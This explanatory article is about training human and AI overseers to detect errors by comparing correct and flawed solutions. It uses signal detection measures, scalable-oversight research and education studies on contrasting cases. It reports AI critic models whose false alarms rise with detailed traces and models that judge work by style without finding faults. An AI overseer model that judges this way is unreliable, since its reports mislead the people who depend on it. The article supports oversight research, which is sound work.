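# Training human and AI overseers by comparing correct and flawed work

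## What overseers do and how error detection is measured

An overseer is a person or AI system that checks another's work and decides whether to accept it. As AI systems write more code, proofs and analyses, more people spend their working hours as overseers, and developers train AI models called critics to find and explain flaws. One way to train people or critics is to show them pairs of solutions, often one correct and one flawed, and have them work out how the two differ.

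On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A mathematician overseeing such work reads someone else's argument without knowing whether it contains an error or where. The reviewer has to notice that a minus should be a plus, decide whether the error invalidates the argument, and trace which later results depend on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into monitoring, which includes noticing that something is wrong, and intervention, which means acting on it, so error detection is part of monitoring.

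The amount of work to check is growing. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), along with the company's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise. An agent can now return half a day's work at once, and the person who receives it has to check whether it is sound.

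### Solving, judging, locating and explaining

Checking draws on several abilities that are easy to confuse. Suppose a model is asked for the sum 505,579 + 900,050 and answers 1,505,629. Solving the problem means producing the right total, 1,405,629. Judging the answer means deciding that it is wrong, which a checker can do with a rough estimate of 1.4 million. Locating the error means pointing to the sixth digit from the right. Explaining it means saying that 5 and 9 make 14, so the digit should be a 4. In longer work, locating the error means finding the first one, because later steps depend on it. Every line after a flipped sign may follow correctly from the line before and still be false. A full critique is a written judgement of whether the work is correct, where it first goes wrong and why.

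An overseer can have one of these abilities without the others. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured some of them separately in language models, using sums like the one above, summaries of short texts, logic puzzles and reading-comprehension questions. They first scored the average quality of a single answer. Then they had the model produce two answers and choose the one it estimated was less likely to contain a flaw, and they scored that answer. Finally, they chose between the two answers by how severe a flaw the model's written critiques pointed out, counting only critiques that a person or a checking program confirmed. For the summaries and logic puzzles, choosing by the model's estimate gave better answers than choosing by its critiques, which suggests that the models could detect some flaws that they could not describe.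 For addition and reading comprehension, choosing by the critiques gave better answers.

Larger models did not close the gap on summaries. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the gap may be hard to close on realistic tasks partly because a model might recognise a human writer's style and judge a summary poor because that writer's summaries usually are, without finding a fault in it. Human checkers can do the same. Researchers who record only verdicts cannot distinguish these checkers from those who found the fault.

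The relation between solving and judging matters most when the overseer knows less than the system under review. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Many proposals for scalable oversight assume that checking is easier than doing, at least once the checker has help. Saunders and colleagues make this assumption explicitly but note its limit, which is that someone checking a plan for dealing with climate change soon meets economic questions as hard as the original one.

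Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching to study the problem with existing people and models. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts judge the outcome only at the end. A simplified first trial used answer keys instead of experts. Participants questioned an unreliable AI assistant through chat while answering exam questions or questions about a long story. They beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. Only four people's results counted for each task, and the trial scored final answers, so it measured how well people solved problems with assistance but not how many of the assistant's errors they noticed.

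Comparison might help overseers here. A contrasting pair is two solutions to the same problem, or to matching problems, chosen so that their similarities and differences are informative. One may be an erroneous example, a worked solution containing a mistake for the learner to study, and the other a reference solution, which is known to be correct. With the sum above, a learner who sees both workings side by side has only one differing digit to explain. The hope is that after enough pairs, the learner will spot similar errors without a correct version to compare against. Does this happen in people, and does training on paired solutions do the same for AI critics? Most of the studies of people measure how well learners solve problems afterwards, which is weaker evidence of error detection than it looks, because someone can add perfectly and still miss a wrong digit in another person's total.

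### Hits, false alarms and the two numbers behind them

To measure error detection, researchers need work whose quality they already know. Many deliberately put mistakes, called planted errors, into some items and mix these items with sound ones. An overseer's hit rate is the share of flawed items they object to, and their false-alarm rate is the same share for sound items. The hit rate means little by itself, since an overseer who objects to every item has a hit rate of 100%.

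Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, turns the two rates into a measure of ability and a measure of caution. It starts from a simple picture. Each item gives the overseer some impression of wrongness, strong or faint. Flawed items give stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap, because some sound work looks odd and some bad work looks fine. The overseer objects whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression from flawed work and the average impression from sound work. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold. The formulas are:

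d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(10%) is −1.28. Going from 89% to 99% raises z much more than going from 50% to 60%, which fits the intuition that the last few errors are the hardest to catch.

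An overseer with a d′ of 0 objects to sound and flawed work at the same rate, and so cannot tell them apart. A c of 0 means that the overseer misses flawed work at the same rate as they reject sound work. A positive c means that they are reluctant to object, and a negative c means that they object readily. Not all papers follow this convention, so readers have to check the sign before comparing studies. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, a positive c marks a tendency to reject an AI system's recommendations.

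When someone catches every error, their hit rate is 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit to the count and one item to the total, so 20 catches out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or about 98%. False alarms are adjusted the same way. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in a test of whether people can tell AI team-mates from human ones.

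### A worked example

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI judge, also called EduPanel, that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated twelve videos on their own. They then saw the AI's score and reasoning for each quality and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers had secretly moved some of the AI's scores by at least two points. After they discarded unclear cases, 26 planted errors remained, which they could compare with 80 scores that were correct to within a point. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

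If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. Since z(44%) is −0.15 and z(10%) is −1.28, d′ is −0.15 + 1.28, or about 1.13, and c is half of 0.15 + 1.28, or about 0.72. The experts could tell incorrect scores from correct ones moderately well, but they were reluctant to object. They caught larger errors more often, with 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors caught.

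The value of c depends partly on the analysis. Counting a neutral 3 as an objection too would have raised both rates and lowered c, with no change in the experts' behaviour. Dong and colleagues therefore also report a figure that needs no cut-off, the probability that a planted error receives a lower agreement rating than a correct score. It was 77%, where guessing would give 50%. This is close to the 79% or so that a d′ of 1.13 implies under the bell-curve model. A miss in this study meant that an expert failed to disagree with a wrong score. Experts seldom copied the wrong score. They changed their own rating in 21% of the cases with a planted error, and only 17% of those changes went towards the planted score.

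About a quarter of the items in this comparison were flawed, far more than a reviewer of a good AI system would see. Suppose the same experts check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 (5%) are flawed. At the same rates, they would catch 22 of the flawed outputs and wrongly object to 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 22 of their 117 objections, about 19%, would be right. Their skill has not changed, but sound outputs are so common that a 10% false-alarm rate produces far more wrong objections than right ones.

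### Why suspicion is not skill

A course for overseers that emphasizes how often AI systems fail may only lower its students' threshold for objecting. That would raise their hit rate, so the course would look successful on a test made only of flawed work. The table starts from the EduPanel figures and compares two hypothetical courses that both raise the hit rate to 71%. One makes students more suspicious and leaves d′ unchanged, while the other teaches them to tell flawed work from sound work. The percentages are rounded.

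| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Objections that are right, if 5% of work is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | 0.72 | 19% |
| After the course that adds suspicion | 71% | 29% | 1.13 | 0.00 | 12% |
| After the course that adds skill | 71% | 10% | 1.85 | 0.36 | 27% |

The suspicious students raise about 307 objections per 1,000 outputs, compared with 117 before the course, and a larger share of their objections are mistaken. The difference between the courses is visible only in the results for the sound items in the test.

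*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a shift of this kind in AI overseers. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations, half of which were correct and half of which broke one of the customer's stated requirements. The models could always see the review that exposed the violation. The researchers varied the trace, an account of the steps the recommending system had supposedly taken, and whether each review was labelled with the name of the restaurant it described. Without the labels, going from no trace to the longest one raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. The hit rate went from 99% to 100%, and d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, and a shift in c from −0.94 to −1.58, rather than a loss of ability, accounted for the drop. The models differed widely. One wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations without a trace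 and 96% with the longest, while two models from Anthropic changed much less.

The planted errors in that experiment were easy to find, so checkers could catch almost no more of them by being more suspicious, and the result may not hold for well-hidden errors. Unlike many studies, Chen and colleagues recorded whether each objection named the requirement that the recommendation had broken, and 98% of the hits did. Recording this shows whether a correct verdict was based on the real error, and guards against crediting a checker who objects to everything.

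More suspicion can still be useful. Chen and colleagues estimate that when half of the work is flawed, the shift caused by a detailed trace would be worthwhile if a missed error were about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm, which may well be true in some safety work. But a supervisor can get the same effect without a training course by telling reviewers to object when in doubt. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related argument that two groups of people using AI recommendations can perform equally well overall but make different kinds of mistakes because they set different thresholds.

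### Effect size and transfer

Studies of training usually compare the average scores of two groups. Because each study uses its own test, researchers express the difference as an effect size, which is the gap between the averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. If trained learners average 75 points, untrained learners average 70 and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.5, and the average trained learner scores higher than about 69% of the untrained ones. Researchers write the effect size as d, or as g when they have applied a small correction for the size of the groups. This d compares groups of people, whereas d′ compares one checker's reactions to flawed and to sound work. A training study can use both by reporting how far a course raised the average d′ of those who took it.

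An effect size also depends on how closely the test resembles the lessons. Near transfer means applying what one has learned to new cases similar to the old ones, and far transfer means applying it to cases that require adapting it. A student who has studied sign errors in algebra shows near transfer by finding one in a new algebra problem. The same student shows far transfer by finding a step in a geometry proof that assumes the conclusion, because that error doesn't involve signs and the student can reuse only the habit of checking what justifies each step. Researchers draw the line between the two in different places, so a description of the test is more informative than the label. Far transfer probably matters more for overseers of AI, since a new model may make mistakes that no one had collected when the course was written.

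## How comparing two cases teaches, and which instructions help

People often learn something from two examples that they wouldn't have learned from either one alone. In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner explained this with structure-mapping theory, which holds that people compare two things by matching their parts according to how those parts relate to one another. For example, the textbook picture of an atom resembles the solar system because electrons circle a much heavier nucleus as planets circle the sun, even though electrons look nothing like planets.

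Young children learn by comparing cases. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers taught 4-year-olds the made-up word "blicket". They applied the word either to one hat or to two, a baseball cap and a fedora. Children who saw both hats more readily applied the word to a sombrero than to an igloo, even though the igloo resembled the hats in shape and colour. Children who saw only one hat remained unsure what the word meant.

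### Lining up two solutions

Alfieri and colleagues divide learning from a pair of cases into five steps. First, someone prompts the learner to compare the cases. The learner then searches for what they share, matches their corresponding parts, forms a mental picture without the details specific to either case, and recalls that picture when a new case comes up.

| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
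| Equation | 3(x + 2) = 6 | 3(x + 2) = 6 |
| First step | 3x + 6 = 6 | x + 2 = 2 |
| Second step | 3x = 0 | x = 0 |
| Third step | x = 0 | |

The equation comes from lessons that Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin (2017) describe in *The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction*, a review of their classroom research. Suppose a teacher asks a student how the two solutions are alike and how they differ. The student sees that both start from the same equation and end with x = 0, and that every line follows from the one above. By matching the first steps, the student also sees that the solver multiplies out the bracket in solution A, but in solution B divides both sides by 3 and leaves the bracket whole, which saves a step. Without matching the steps, the student might have noticed only that one solution was shorter.

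Next, the student generalizes from the particular numbers to the idea that one can treat a bracket as a single quantity. This helps with later equations such as 3(x + 2) + 5(x + 2) = 16. Three brackets plus five brackets make eight brackets, so 8(x + 2) = 16, which gives x + 2 = 2 and x = 0.

The same matching can locate an error. If the correct line 3x + 6 = 6 stands beside a flawed version, 3x + 2 = 6, the only mismatch is a 2 that should be a 6. Someone who learns the general rule, that the number outside the bracket multiplies every term inside it, can later find the same slip in other equations without a correct version, while someone who only understands these two lines better may miss it. Alfieri and colleagues consider both outcomes possible. They reason that if comparison mainly produces general rules, its advantage over other kinds of study should be larger for far transfer than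 for near transfer. If it mainly deepens the understanding of particular cases, the advantage should appear only on similar problems.

Some lessons depend on a difference that beginners would not think to look for. A diagonal brace keeps a frame from swaying, but young children prefer to build with horizontal and vertical pieces. Gentner et al. (2015) tested whether comparing model buildings could teach children that diagonals make a structure stable. *Structural Alignment and Linguistic Contrast Help Children Learn a Key Principle* reports later studies in which comparison did help children understand the brace, and contrasting words could lead them to look for a contrast between the objects. This happened even without deliberate teaching. The children were learning to build rather than to inspect someone else's building, but the result suggests that the names a course gives to sound and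 faulty features may affect what its students compare.

### Comparing first, explaining afterwards

Schwartz and Bransford (1998), in *A Time for Telling*, put more weight on differences. They argue that beginners often get little from a lecture because they cannot yet perceive the distinctions it explains. Anyone can understand a sentence about a dressmaker cutting cloth with scissors, but an expert also knows that a dressmaker's shears have off-centre blades so one blade can rest on the table, and that a barber's shears are pointed to snip close to the scalp. Someone who has compared several pairs of scissors side by side has noticed such features and is ready to learn what they are for. Schwartz and Bransford call examples that bring out these distinctions "contrasting cases".

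In an older experiment they cite, adults learned names for the letters of an unfamiliar alphabet. Beforehand, some spent ten minutes contrasting each letter with the others, some spent twelve minutes copying the letters, and some did not see them. Those who had contrasted the letters learned the names fastest. Those who had copied them took as long as those with no preparation.

Schwartz and Bransford then tested the idea in three psychology courses. The lessons covered eight findings about human memory, such as that people remember more of a text when they know what it is about. Four findings were about how familiar routines, like a visit to the doctor, affect what people recall, and four were about how people take in new material. The contrasting cases were simplified raw data from classic experiments. One set listed what six people had written when asked what happens at a doctor's appointment.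 Students had to find the important patterns and graph them, without any explanation of why the patterns arose.

In the first experiment, 21 undergraduates studied eight findings, divided into two groups. They analysed the data for one group of findings and read a summary of the data for the other, with the groups swapped for half of the class. Everyone then heard the same lecture on all eight findings. A week later, the students predicted the results of a new experiment, in which people would try to recall an obscure passage about washing clothes after seeing it with or without its title. They based their predictions mainly on the findings whose data they had analysed. On a true-or-false test of the eight findings, they averaged 93% whether they had analysed the data or read the summary.

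The true-or-false test is closer to an overseer's task than the prediction test, because students had to judge whether someone else's statement was correct. But nearly everyone passed it, so it was too easy to reveal a difference in skill. The prediction test measured whether students could recognise, without a hint, where a finding applied. An overseer also needs to do this, but the students didn't have to find a mistake.

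The second experiment compared data analysis with a more demanding kind of reading. Eighteen graduate students analysed data on one group of findings and then read a chapter about them. For the other group, they read a chapter and wrote a summary of two or three pages. They noted about as many of the findings in their summaries as in their graphs, and estimated that they spent about the same time on each task. The analysis still led to more correct predictions a week or so later. Students used a finding in their predictions 44% of the time when they had overlooked it in the data and only read about it afterwards, but only 26% of the time when they had written about it in a summary. Remembering their own discoveries therefore cannot explain the whole benefit. Schwartz and Bransford think that noticing some distinctions prepared the students to understand others when they read about them.

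In the third experiment, neither analysing data nor hearing a lecture worked well without the other. All 36 students first learned one set of findings by doing both. They then studied a second set in one of three ways, with equal study time. One third analysed data for 80 minutes and heard a lecture two days later, one third summarised a chapter and heard the lecture, and one third analysed the data twice and heard no lecture. A week later, the students who had analysed the data and heard the lecture made 43.8% of the possible predictions, compared with 16.7% for those who had analysed the data twice and 14.6% for those who had summarised the chapter.

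The three experiments involved 75 students, one subject area and one prediction test, and they compared whole methods of teaching. The students who did worse had usually not worked with raw data at all, so the benefit might come partly from graphing the data, or from puzzling over something before hearing the answer, rather than from comparison itself. Schwartz and Bransford acknowledge that they could not isolate the cause, and they leave open whether the same activities would have worked in the opposite order. Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011) later studied order in *Practicing versus inventing with contrasting cases*, where they compared explaining physics to adolescents before they solved problems with explaining it afterward. They conclude that explaining first can prevent students from learning the deeper structure of a problem, which leaves them less able to transfer what they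 know.

If the same holds for error detection, a course for overseers should let students puzzle over a pair before telling them the type of error. Students may need more help with long pairs, such as two 30-page proofs or two versions of a large program, which are far more complex than a list of events at the doctor's. According to Roelle and Berthold's *Effects of Comparing Contrasting Cases and Inventing on Learning*, an instruction to compare may not be enough for learners to find the relevant similarities and differences when the cases are complex. One alternative they consider is to have learners invent explanations for the similarities and differences they detect.

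### What 57 experiments found

A meta-analysis by Alfieri and colleagues combined the results of 57 experiments in which some people learned by comparing cases and others learned in some other way. Across 336 tests, the average advantage of comparison was d = 0.50. When each experiment counted once, however many tests it contained, the average was 0.60.

How much comparing two cases helps depends on the alternative. People who compared two cases did much better than people who saw only one of them (d = 0.92), but they had also seen more material. The fairest test gives both groups the same cases and lets only one group see them together. In that test the advantage was smaller (d = 0.37), meaning the average person who compared the cases did better than about 64% of those who studied them one after another.

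The analysis also examined 15 features of the experiments, called moderators, that might make the effect larger or smaller. The table gives the results that matter most for designing a lesson. The intervals show the range of average effects compatible with the data.

| Feature of the experiment | Effect of comparison (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Learners looked for similarities | 0.68 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
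| Learners looked for similarities and differences | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.36 |
| Learners looked for differences only | −0.19 | −0.30 to −0.07 |
| Teacher or text gave the principle after the comparison | 1.18 | 0.93 to 1.44 |
| Teacher or text gave the principle before the comparison | 0.37 | 0.24 to 0.50 |
| Nobody gave the principle | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.54 |
| Test followed at once | 0.57 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
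| Test came later the same day | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.64 |
| Test came on a later day | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.34 |
| Test measured near transfer | 0.52 | 0.46 to 0.58 |
| Test measured far transfer | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.48 |

Each row of the table averages a different collection of experiments, so asking for similarities and explaining the principle afterwards won't necessarily produce a large effect. Researchers could randomly assign people within an experiment to compare cases or not, but nobody randomly assigned the experiments themselves to ask for similarities or differences. Those that asked for similarities also differed in their subjects, tests and delays. Alfieri and colleagues looked for such overlaps and checked whether each pattern held within subgroups, and they found that the advantage of looking for similarities did. But this kind of check deals with only one overlap at a time, and only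 with features that they recorded.

Two of the most striking figures come from very few studies. All 29 tests behind the 1.18 come from Schwartz and Bransford's three experiments, so the figure does not independently confirm their results. The −0.19 for instructions to look for differences comes from seven tests in a single 2009 algebra experiment. Many of the students were beginners who found it hard to compare two unfamiliar methods, so the poor result may have more to do with what they knew than with the instruction.

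The advantage of looking for similarities rests on many more tests (198), but it may not carry over to error detection. In most of the experiments, both cases illustrated the same principle. In one well-known pair, a general must capture a fortress and a fire chief must put out a fire. Each succeeds by splitting a large force into smaller ones that converge on the target from several directions. The lesson is what the stories share, and their differences, such as soldiers in one and water in the other, are distractions. When one solution is right and the other contains a mistake, the lesson is in the difference. Alfieri and colleagues recommend looking only for similarities when both cases show the same concept or procedure, and note that few studies contrasted different ones. Most of the tests did not require learners to tell several concepts or procedures apart.

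The meta-analysis also counts Schwartz and Bransford's experiments among those that asked for similarities, although the students were looking for patterns in data and the theory behind the lessons concerns the distinctions they would notice. This makes the difference between the two instructions less clear, because the label covers activities that a teacher would describe quite differently. Without the 29 tests from these experiments, a simple average for similarities would fall from 0.68 to about 0.6, still well above the 0.28 for asking for both.

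For pairs that differ in an important way, Alfieri and colleagues suggest asking about similarities first and differences second. A biology teacher might first ask why a cactus and a yeast are both eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, and then ask what makes one a plant and the other a fungus. Structure-mapping theory supports this order, because a learner has to line up two cases before their differences make sense. A learner comparing two solutions would first match the corresponding steps and then find the first point where the solutions conflict. This order seems a sensible default for training overseers, but the meta-analysis did not test it in that setting.

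It is unclear from the transfer results whether people keep a general rule or a better understanding of the particular cases. The overall advantage was larger for near transfer, which suggests a better understanding of the cases. In mathematics, however, the effect was larger for far transfer (0.41) than for near transfer (0.18). Comparison helped somewhat with both, so learners probably took away some of each.

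The fall from 0.57 on immediate tests to 0.22 on later days is a greater concern for training, since overseers have to use what they learned for months. Alfieri and colleagues suggest that people hold conclusions from a comparison only tentatively and forget them unless something confirms them. This fits their finding of no significant drop over time when an explanation followed the comparison, but that finding again comes from Schwartz and Bransford's students.

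Some of the null results are just as uncertain. General instructions to compare worked about as well as questions that directed learners to the important details. But the experiments with general instructions usually used richly detailed cases from outside mathematics and science, while the guided experiments tended to use simpler ones. The guidance may have made up for a disadvantage of the simpler cases, or the extra detail may have helped the learners who had no guidance. Alfieri and colleagues also found that learners did no better when the materials listed a case's key features. Two years earlier, in *Aligning the Structural Components Across Learning Tasks of Case Comparisons*, Alfieri, Nokes and Schunn (2011) had reported that such lists did help, based on the same number of experiments and tests. The conclusion evidently depended on details of coding or analysis.

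The overall average may also be somewhat too high. The six experiments from conference proceedings averaged only 0.28, compared with 0.59 in the leading journals and 0.73 in other journals. A preference among journals for large effects would produce this pattern, although six experiments are too few to be sure. Alfieri and colleagues calculate that it would take 2,795 unpublished experiments to make the benefit statistically insignificant, but this calculation concerns whether there is any effect and gives little information about its size. The analysis of moderators counts several tests taken by the same learners as separate results, which probably makes the intervals in the table too narrow.

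Hardly any of the 57 experiments resembled an overseer's work. Two tested whether people could tell similar checkerboard patterns apart after seeing them together. The effects were 0.60 and 1.05, but with only 8 and 12 people in each condition, both intervals included zero. In another, students learning speech therapy used a theory of language learning to critique a recorded session and then compared their critique with an expert's. They learned more than students who had lectures and readings, with an effect of 0.65, but each group had 11 people and this interval also included zero. Comparing critiques might suit overseers well, because it gives them feedback on their judgement as well as on the work, but this study was too small to show whether it does.

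### Two correct methods, and what learners already know

The meta-analysis leaves open what happens when learners compare two different procedures, and research on school algebra provides better evidence. In a 2007 experiment by Rittle-Johnson and Star, 70 seventh-grade students worked in pairs for three lessons on solved equations like the one above. Half of the pairs saw two correct methods side by side and explained how they compared. The others saw the same solutions one at a time and explained each separately. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues report that the students who compared methods improved more at solving equations and at choosing an efficient method, which the researchers call procedural flexibility. Their understanding of algebraic concepts improved no more than the other students' did.

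The flexibility score included whether students accepted unconventional ways of solving an equation. Overseers need this tolerance too, because a checker who knows only one method may object to correct work that uses another. Comparing correct methods might reduce these false alarms, which would be a reason for a course on finding errors to include some pairs in which both solutions are correct. But checkers might also accept more correct work only because they accept more of everything (a shift in response bias), so a test would have to include invalid methods.

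The choice of pair affected what students learned. In a study of 162 students, Rittle-Johnson and Star had some compare two methods for solving one equation and others compare two equations solved in the same or a similar way. All improved about equally at solving equations, but those who compared methods gained more flexibility and conceptual understanding. In five experiments by Stephen Reed and colleagues, comparing two algebra word problems that shared a method, along with their solutions, did not help college students learn or transfer the method, partly because the similarities they named were too general or too superficial to be useful. Comparing easily confused problems has worked better. Students who compared examples of algebraic addition and multiplication solved problems more accurately than students who studied all the addition examples before the multiplication ones. Learners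 can use the difference within such a pair to see which rule applies, which is closer to what a checker has to decide.

How much a learner gains from comparison also depends on what they already know. In 2009 Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin taught equation solving to 236 seventh- and eighth-grade students whose schools had given them little practice at it. Students who had tried to use algebra on a preliminary test learned more procedures and became more flexible by comparing methods. Students who had not tried to use algebra did better at solving equations, flexibility and understanding concepts when they studied the methods one at a time. The beginners who compared methods finished less of the material and seemed overwhelmed. Whether comparison helped depended on whether students already knew something about one of the methods, not on their general ability in mathematics.

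This seems to conflict with the meta-analysis, which found similar benefits for learners with little, some and extensive experience. But its three categories were broad and compared people across very different experiments. The algebra study is the better guide because it measured knowledge of the methods themselves and followed students through the same lessons. Its explanation also fits structure-mapping theory. Learners who know one method can use it to make sense of the other, step by step, while those who know neither have to understand both and match them at the same time. That places heavy demands on working memory, the limited capacity for keeping information in mind.

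Beginners can benefit from comparing methods if the lesson is slower. A 2012 follow-up study covered fewer types of problem, used fewer examples and questions, and added 30 minutes of teaching. This time, among 198 eighth-grade students with little previous instruction, those who compared methods became more flexible than those who studied them one at a time, whether or not they had used algebra beforehand. They were still more flexible a month later. The two groups did equally well at solving equations and understanding concepts.

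The same study also tested an alternative: teaching one method on the first day and comparing it with others on the second. Students in this group learned least. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues had expected the delay to help beginners, and they suspect that other versions might, such as introducing both methods early and postponing only the comparison. The result is a reason not to assume that a day of correct examples will prepare overseers to compare. A teacher could instead check whether each student can follow one of the two solutions before asking how the solutions differ.

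Good materials also help little if teachers don't use them. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues produced 141 pairs of solved problems for a full year of algebra, including some that set a correct solution against an incorrect one. Each pair came with questions that asked students to understand the two solutions, then compare them, and finally draw a general lesson. In early trials, teachers sometimes skipped the last part, so the researchers added a page that stated the lesson outright.

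They then randomly assigned 141 teachers either to use the pairs once or twice a week or to teach as usual. Many teachers dropped out before the school year began. Those who stayed in the first group had attended a 35-hour course, and when they used the materials, they used them well. But on average they used them in only 19 class periods, for a total of 140 minutes in the year, and 18% reported never using them. At the end of the year, their students knew no more algebra than the other group's students. Students whose teachers had used the pairs more were better at procedures such as solving equations and drawing graphs, but they showed no clear gain in flexibility, understanding of concepts or standardized test scores.

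## Pairing a correct solution with a wrong one

The algebra materials by Rittle-Johnson and colleagues included some pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. These pairs are closer to an overseer's work than pairs of correct methods, because the learner has to decide what is wrong with someone's reasoning. There are good theoretical reasons to expect them to teach well, but the experimental results are less consistent, and few researchers tested whether students became better at finding errors.

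### What a wrong solution can add

Suppose a teacher asks two students which is larger, 0.25 or 0.7. The first picks 0.25, because 25 is more than 7. The second writes 0.7 as 0.70, compares 25 hundredths with 70 hundredths, and picks 0.7. The first student is reading the digits after the decimal point as a whole number. This is a misconception, a mistaken belief that repeatedly leads to the same kind of error. A teacher who sees only answers may not notice it, because the student's method often gives the right one. For example, the same student would correctly pick 0.75 over 0.2, because 75 is more than 2.

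The two solutions to the first question differ only in the value they give the same digits, and the answer depends on that value. A second correct solution would show again that comparing hundredths works, but not that reading the digits as a whole number fails.

*The effect of worked examples on student learning and error anticipation* (Barbieri, Booth and colleagues, 2021) draws on two older theories to explain why pairing a correct solution with a wrong one might help. According to the psychologist Robert Siegler, people know several strategies for a problem, some right and some wrong, that compete each time it comes up. A student can learn to compare hundredths and still fall back on the whole-number method a week later. Studying that method as a mistake helps the student accept that it is wrong and rely more on the correct one. In Stellan Ohlsson's theory, learners who explain why a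 step is wrong identify the features of the problem that make it wrong, and so learn when a method applies.

A third explanation, cascade theory, describes problem solving as a series of impasses, reflections and repairs. At an impasse, the learner knows no step that leads towards the goal, and has to stop and think. *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples* explains that an erroneous example may be more likely than a correct one to cause an impasse. Learners can easily accept a correct solution without understanding it.

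On these accounts, part of what students gain from mistakes is negative knowledge, or knowing what does not work and why. A student with negative knowledge of decimals knows that a decimal with more digits is not necessarily larger, and can explain what is wrong with the argument that it is. This could help students solve problems, since they can rule out the bad method, and should help even more when they check someone else's work, since they have seen the mistake before.

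Barbieri, Booth and colleagues report that teachers in the United States tend to avoid discussing errors, partly because they fear students will adopt them. Putting a correct solution next to the wrong one might reduce this risk. It also means students don't have to hold the correct version in working memory while they study the flawed one.

### Correct and incorrect solutions side by side

The best-known experiment in favour of these pairs was on decimals. Durkin reported it in *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples for Learning* (2009), and Durkin and Rittle-Johnson published it as an article in 2012. The experiment randomly assigned 74 fourth- and fifth-grade students to compare either two correct solutions or a correct solution with an incorrect one. Both groups made comparisons, so any difference between them should come from the wrong solution rather than from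 comparing itself.

The students who saw mistakes learned the correct procedures better and remembered more of the key concepts. They also talked more often about correct ideas, such as how large a decimal is, in their explanations during the lessons. Durkin concludes that mistakes help partly by drawing attention to the correct concepts. The tests measured knowledge of decimals, so they do not show whether the students could find a mistake in new work.

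A larger experiment did not confirm the benefit. In a 2012 dissertation, *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude*, Durkin randomly assigned 342 students in the same grades to three groups. One group compared correct and incorrect solutions side by side, another studied correct and incorrect solutions one at a time, and the third studied only correct solutions, also one at a time. Students worked with a partner for about two hours. On average, the groups ended with similar knowledge of concepts and procedures and made misconception errors about equally often.

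The dissertation did not repeat the earlier experiment exactly, because none of its groups compared two correct solutions. This should have made a benefit easier to find, since the students with side-by-side pairs had both the comparison and the mistakes, while the third group had neither. Yet the students with pairs learned no more than the third group. The dissertation's larger sample is another reason to give its result more weight. With two equal groups in a sample of 74, a simple comparison reaches statistical significance only if the groups differ by almost half a standard deviation, so small experiments that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. With about 114 students in each group, the second experiment could detect effects little more than half as large.

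However, among students who had made few misconception errors beforehand, those who compared the solutions side by side learned procedures less well than those who studied them one after the other. Durkin suggests that comparison may overwhelm some students. The algebra experiments with two correct methods showed that this is plausible for beginners. Students with few misconceptions seem less likely to be overwhelmed, though some may have known so little about decimals that they guessed, which produces errors without a pattern. The difference also appeared on only one of the outcomes, so it may be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that misconceptions are durable, since after the lessons about 36% of students were still highly confident when they made errors.

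*Enhancing students' critical thinking skills* (Van Peppen, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2021) tested such pairs with adults, 170 first-year students at a Dutch university of applied sciences. The lessons dealt with two kinds of faulty reasoning. In the first, people judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. For example, if everything you can smoke is healthy, and you can smoke cigarettes, it follows that cigarettes are healthy. Most people call this argument invalid because they know the conclusion is false, but the argument is valid and the fault is in a premise. In the second, people think two events together, such as being old and having a heart attack, are more probable than one of them alone, which can't be true.

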